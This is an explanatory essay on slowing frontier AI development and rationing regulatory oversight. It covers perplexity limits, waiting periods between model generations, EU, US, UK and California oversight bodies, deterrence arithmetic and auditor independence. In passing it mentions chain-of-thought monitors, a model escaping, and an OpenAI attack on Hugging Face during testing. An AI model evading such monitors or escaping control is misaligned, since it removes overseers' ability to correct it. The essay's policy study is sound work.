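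It is hard to decide where to set a limit on perplexity. In a list of weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki accepts that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that small gains near it will bring larger jumps in ability. Developers also train and test on different data, so their scores are difficult to compare. The biggest weakness is that perplexity doesn't measure progress from teaching a model to reason at length. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although almost three years separated them. A limit based on perplexity alone could have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. Pachocki proposes using other measurements alongside it, and these would have had to capture most of the progress in that period.

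A limit based on perplexity may still be better than one based on computing power. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A compute limit would miss that progress, while a perplexity limit would capture at least the part that improves pretraining.

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Developers would need to settle all three before they reached the limit, because otherwise the first company to reach it would have a strong interest in an easy test.

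In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a legal limit on the speed of AI development. He rejects stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers must slow down enough to proceed safely. He proposes that they wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, a period that a qualified agency could extend. This would give researchers time to study each new model. The immediate aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement.

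A fixed wait between model generations slows development more as AI speeds up research. Suppose each generation takes 120 days to produce the next, or about three generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce this to 2.7 generations and a 75-day wait to 1.9. If automation cut the 120 days to 20, there would be 18 generations a year with no wait, about 11 with a 14-day wait and fewer than four with a 75-day wait. Even if research took no time, a 60-day wait would limit development to about six generations a year.

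The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait. A developer could also split one large advance into several small ones, none of which counted as a much more capable model. The law would have to measure progress from a fixed starting point to prevent this.

Anthropic is trialling a 14-day version. During those days, models it considers safe for internal use can still do safety and security research. This exemption puts safety work first when a new model becomes available, but some work is hard to classify. A tool that runs experiments faster, for example, would help both safety researchers and the people building the next model.

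Amodei would also require risk assessments before training and internal use, testing and audits by government agencies or licensed organisations, and independent evaluators inside each company. Authorities could block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards were not good enough for their abilities. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes, the main difference from OpenAI's plan is that decisions would be governed by law in Amodei's proposal and by an agreement between developers in OpenAI's.

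### Objections to slowing down

Some opponents think the danger is overstated. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers use, dismissed warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives", according to CBS News. Others accept some danger but fear that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. In the race model, that argument has some weight if Chinese systems would be considerably more dangerous and the American lead is short. Amodei himself opposes a halt that would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

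*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the investor David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused an Anthropic co-founder of "regulatory capture", meaning that the company was using fear to obtain rules that suited it. Albergotti thought that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their warnings, but sincere people can also propose rules that protect their own company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that large developers with many lawyers would write the rules and shut others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also quotes his objection that Amodei says nothing about controlling the regulators who would hold this power.

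Amodei's proposal covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. But a company catching up would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious competitor. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion and 10% at one earning $200 million. A waiting period is fairer in this respect because it delays large and small developers by the same number of days. Lawmakers could reduce the remaining unfairness by paying for the required tests with public funds.

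Developers that agree to slow down together also risk antitrust claims, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit supply. In September, Amodei suggested that the US government might grant waivers so that companies could agree on safety standards, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. Companies face much less of this risk if they delay their own models without consulting anyone or are obeying a law. The standards agreed between developers that OpenAI prefers carry more risk, particularly if they set a date or a ceiling for new models.

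Other critics think the pauses are too small. In the same September essay, Amodei said that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. A year is almost nine times as long as Anthropic's minimum delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that Anthropic had earlier held back Mythos for about four months with far less publicity. It also points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while the next model's training was on hold. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz had suggested that Anthropic release no new Opus or Mythos model until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Google had begun releasing its Gemini 4 models by November, so Anthropic could argue that a competitor had caught up.

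The six-week delay may be enough for a specific job, such as moving training to a more secure cluster, but is unlikely to be enough for alignment research whose length nobody can predict. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, but it has not published its criteria.

Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders can't confirm the delay, since they never saw the original date and won't see training begin. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October provides some evidence, because it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors could have legal consequences. Evaluators working inside the company could provide better evidence by recording the planned start date, the conditions for starting and the day training begins.

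## How regulators ration limited oversight

Governments that oversee AI developers also run short of specialists, and they have to divide their attention among many companies. Those companies hold most of the information that regulators need. A developer that doubts one of its safeguards can read its own logs the same day, but a regulator has to ask for them, may not know which ones exist, and gets them from a company with a reason to make them look good.

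### Staff, money and powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Shortly before then, the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit. The office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, according to the Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But in late September the New York Times still counted about 40 people in the safety unit, as Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026),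 so many of the 38 may work on other parts of the law.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) this autumn. It has no permanent head and no longer publishes its test results, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Britain's AISI is much better funded. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, and in October the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

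| Body | Staff | Money | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140, about 40 of them in AI safety | €46.5 million (2025 figure) | Can demand access and changes, and impose fines |
| US CAISSI | Less than a third of AISI's | $10 million a year, plus a loan | None |
| UK AISI | More than three times CAISSI's | About £66 million a year | None |

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the European budget, and its *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares British and American staff. The loan brings the American centre's funding to about $15 million this year, roughly a sixth of the British budget. The difference shows in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their mid-2026 models, which list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the American centre found.

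More money would help the American centre but would not oblige companies to act on its findings. The European office can oblige companies to act but has too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* points out that the EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to hire that many. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described the same difficulty to Congress and suggested bringing experts in temporarily, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

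### Thresholds that decide who has duties

Legal thresholds save regulators work by excluding most companies without examining them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on training compute, but lawmakers replaced that test with California's revenue test.

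A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts. For most language models it is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and crosses the threshold.

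But fixed thresholds go out of date. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. The three-year figure is below both thresholds. Training compute, like perplexity, also does not measure what a model gains by reasoning for longer.

The revenue test is meant to spare small companies and is easy to check from accounts, but it can also spare a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells almost nothing. Under SB 53, such a company must still report serious incidents and publish basic information about its frontier models, but it does not have to publish a safety framework. A regulator that relied on revenue alone would scrutinise the company closely only after its product had become a commercial success.

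California's 2025 expert report proposed combining compute with a model's abilities, number of commercial users and level of risk, and updating the thresholds as technology changes, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. This would catch more of the dangerous models, but testing their abilities takes up the specialist time that the threshold was meant to save. The EU compromises by using compute as the first screen and letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach justify it, although the Commission has only about 40 safety staff and can't look for many such models.

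A company can be above every threshold while the law doesn't cover its riskiest activity. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fell into what Uuk, summarising the New York Times report, calls a murky area. SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

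### Phased duties and the European postponement

Lawmakers can also spread the work over time. The AI Act banned some practices in February 2025 and put duties on providers of general-purpose models in August 2025, which the AI Office could enforce a year later. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan, were due to apply in August 2026. The rules for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to apply in August 2027.

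In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the first group of duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission argued for the delay because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure, for example, but leaves standards to specify how companies can meet such requirements. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. Without one, each company has to interpret the requirements itself, and each inspector has to judge that interpretation from scratch. The Commission argued that this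 would raise costs considerably. It would also take a lot of inspectors' time, so a delay could let a small authority check more companies once the rules apply.

The EU's data protection authorities objected to the delay in a joint opinion in January 2026. They worried about postponing the core protections while AI was changing so fast, and asked lawmakers to keep the original date for some duties, such as transparency, and to make the delay as short as possible. A company doesn't need a finished standard to tell a job applicant that software is ranking them. The New York Times report attributes the act's slow progress to European leaders' fears about competitiveness. If so, finishing the standards will not remove the pressure for another delay.

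The delay exempts some systems indefinitely, because the high-risk rules apply to most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. If companies launch 100 such systems a month, a 16-month delay exempts another 1,600 until they are significantly redesigned. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch just before the start date and then change their systems as little as possible.

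The Commission first proposed tying the start date to the readiness of standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for the first group. The final law fixes the dates instead, so companies can plan ahead and standards bodies can't delay the rules by working slowly. But the rules won't start earlier if the standards are ready in spring 2027, and if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice.

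The 2026 law also shows that a duty can start quickly when the rule is simple. Its ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed rules.

### Whom to inspect

The AI Office began by sending two sets of formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Such requests need few specialists because the companies do most of the work. The office can then save its own model evaluations for companies whose answers are inadequate.

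SaferAI, a research organisation, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, warned against neglecting biological risks just because they have not yet produced a visible incident, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Dagens PS, worries that the office will respond to headlines by assigning all its staff to cybersecurity and loss of control, leaving none for other harms.

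The best evidence for targeting inspections comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with a pollution regulator there, which doubled its inspections of some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Those plants polluted only slightly less. The paper estimates that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. However, the regulator had a long record of which plants were dirty, and nobody has a comparable record for AI companies.

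If inspections are purely targeted, low-ranked companies also know they won't be inspected. Suppose a regulator can make 20 inspections a year and oversees ten leading developers and 90 smaller ones. If it inspects each leading developer twice, the smaller ones have no chance of an inspection. If it instead uses five inspections on smaller developers chosen at random, each of the 90 has a 5.6% chance of being inspected that year, and the leading developers still get 1.5 inspections each on average.

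Random visits also test the ranking, but slowly. If ten visits over two years find no violations, the regulator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about a quarter of the smaller companies are breaking the rules. It should therefore not move its random visits elsewhere after only a couple of years without finding a violation.

### What it takes to deter a company

A company that considers only money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. If G is the gain, p the chance of detection and F the penalty, the penalty deters the company when

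p × F > G, or F > G ÷ p.

Suppose the company would gain €20 million by skipping a required safeguard. At a 10% chance of detection, only a penalty above €200 million deters it. At 40%, a penalty above €50 million is enough.

The maximum legal fine may be too low to deter violations. The AI Act limits fines on providers of general-purpose models to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. A fine of €200 million requires turnover above €6.7 billion, and one of €50 million requires turnover above €1.7 billion. A company with a turnover of €1 billion can be fined at most €30 million, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 67% to deter a violation that gains it €20 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. At a 10% chance of detection, one such penalty deters only companies that would gain less than $100,000.

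Raising the penalty costs a regulator almost nothing, while raising the chance of detection takes staff. The economist Gary Becker showed in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that rare inspections with very high fines therefore look efficient. But courts hesitate to impose an enormous fine for a modest breach, and a company can't pay more than it has. A fine also comes too late if the breach has already caused a catastrophe.

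Whistleblowers are a cheaper way to raise the chance of detection. If inspections alone would detect 10% of violations and employees would independently report 30%, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%, and the necessary penalty falls from €200 million to about €54 million. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Publicity adds to the penalty itself, so a company that would lose €100 million of business after a public finding can be deterred with a smaller fine.

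None of this helps much with violations that a company doesn't know about, such as the gap in Anthropic's biology filters. The threat of a larger fine might have made the company look for gaps sooner, but advice on how to find them could have helped as much.

### Starting with advice and ending with a ban

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose that regulators start with persuasion and become stricter only if a company doesn't cooperate. They picture this as a pyramid. Most cases end at the wide base, with advice. Fewer reach a warning and then a penalty, and very few companies lose their licence. A company that starts to cooperate moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite think companies listen to advice partly because they know the regulator can impose severe penalties.

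The approach can save a great deal of staff time. Suppose advice takes a regulator 10 hours, a warning 40, a penalty case 1,000 and the removal of a licence 5,000, and that 80% of companies comply at each step. For 100 violations the regulator needs

100 × 10 + 20 × 40 + 4 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 5,000 = 9,800 hours,

compared with 100,000 hours to start 100 penalty cases. If only half comply at each step, the total is 90,500 hours. A unit of 36 people with 1,500 useful hours each has 54,000 a year, so it could manage in the first case but not in the second.

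The AI Office's powers form a similar pyramid, rising from requests for information to evaluations, orders, fines and, at the top, exclusion from the European market. Exclusion is hard to use because businesses across Europe depend on a handful of models, and recent European fines on American technology companies have already angered President Trump. If companies conclude that the office will never ban a leading model, they will also take its advice less seriously.

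The method also assumes that regulator and company meet often enough for each to respond to the other, which a small office with many companies can't manage. Frequent friendly contact can also lead to capture, in which officials come to see matters as the company does. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, so that they could object to a lenient decision. That is harder in AI, where the evidence may include details of how to attack a system or make a weapon.

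Going step by step is also too slow when harm spreads quickly or can't be undone. A regulator that learns a model has escaped should not begin with a letter of advice. In November 2026 a panel of experts proposed that California be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model if its developer refuses to contain it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also proposed cutting the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours. The state would need people on duty who could understand such a report, because a mistaken shutdown could do serious damage.

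### What nuclear safety learned about grading by risk

Nuclear regulators use a graded approach, with stricter controls where an accident is more likely or would be worse. A power reactor gets far more inspections than a hospital's radiation source. The approach fails when the regulator puts something in the wrong grade, and the regulator often has to rely on the operator for the facts used in grading.

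In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was worried about cracks in parts that pass through the lids of certain reactors, and asked for inspections by the end of the year. The owner of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in spring. Commission staff drafted an order to close the plant, but let it run until 16 February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only an inner lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

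The commission's inspector general later concluded that the delay was due in large part to a wish to limit the owner's costs. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that the commission had regarded the owner as a good performer, and that its inspectors had seen signs of the leak without recognising them. The owner had also given the commission inaccurate information about its own earlier inspections. Because the plant had a good record, the commission scrutinised it less and so was less likely to learn that the record was wrong.

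An AI regulator could repeat this mistake if it scrutinised companies less because their safety documents were polished. It can reduce this risk by basing each company's grade partly on evidence the company doesn't control, such as outside tests, employee reports and occasional surprise inspections.

### Licensed auditors and evaluators inside companies

Outside auditors can do work that a government can't hire enough people to do, because companies pay their fees and government pay scales don't apply. In September 2026, California passed two laws to build up this profession. AB 1405 sets up a public registry, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell AI audits needed to comply with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who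 was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years.

The other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of independent verification organisations. The state will designate them based on evidence of their expertise and can suspend them for conflicts of interest or poor work. They may accept market-rate fees from the company they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before the law's deadline, and to complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

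SB 813 does not require companies to be audited. Its main incentive is that if someone sues over harm from a model, the court can consider an audit without treating it as decisive. An earlier draft presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have encouraged more audits but also made lenient auditors very valuable to developers.

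The main threat to auditors' independence is that companies can still choose them. Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), she proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. California's expert panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

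An experiment suggests that regulators can make audits more honest by changing how auditors are assigned, paid and checked. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 plants in Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Many auditors reported readings just inside the legal limit, whatever the true level. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The safety of an AI model is much harder to measure twice than smoke, so repeat checks would be more expensive in AI and their results easier to dispute.

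The panel also recommends making audits compulsory, which would bring in companies that would never volunteer. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says organisations tend to do the minimum when they have an assessment only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

Newsom also asked the panel whether auditors should work inside the leading companies. An embedded auditor can talk to engineers and notice undocumented problems. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff and to let those groups control what they publish. Using several groups makes it harder for a company to rely on one friendly auditor. The American nuclear regulator has long stationed inspectors at power plants, but those at Davis-Besse still missed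 the leak. An embedded auditor therefore also needs the knowledge to interpret what they see and someone outside who will ask difficult questions.

Five full-time evaluators at each of ten companies would total 50 people, more than the AI Office's whole safety unit. In the first few years, compulsory audits could move scarce specialists between jobs more than increase their number, although steady demand should encourage more people to train.

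Licensing lets a regulator concentrate on checking the auditors. Suppose eight auditors each carry out 25 audits a year, and the state repeats a random 5% of the 200, or ten. A single bad audit has only a 5% chance of detection, but an auditor whose audits are all bad has about a 72% chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.95²⁵). That may be enough to deter it, since it could lose its licence and all its customers. The state needs only enough staff to repeat ten audits, but they must be good enough to find what a professional auditor missed.
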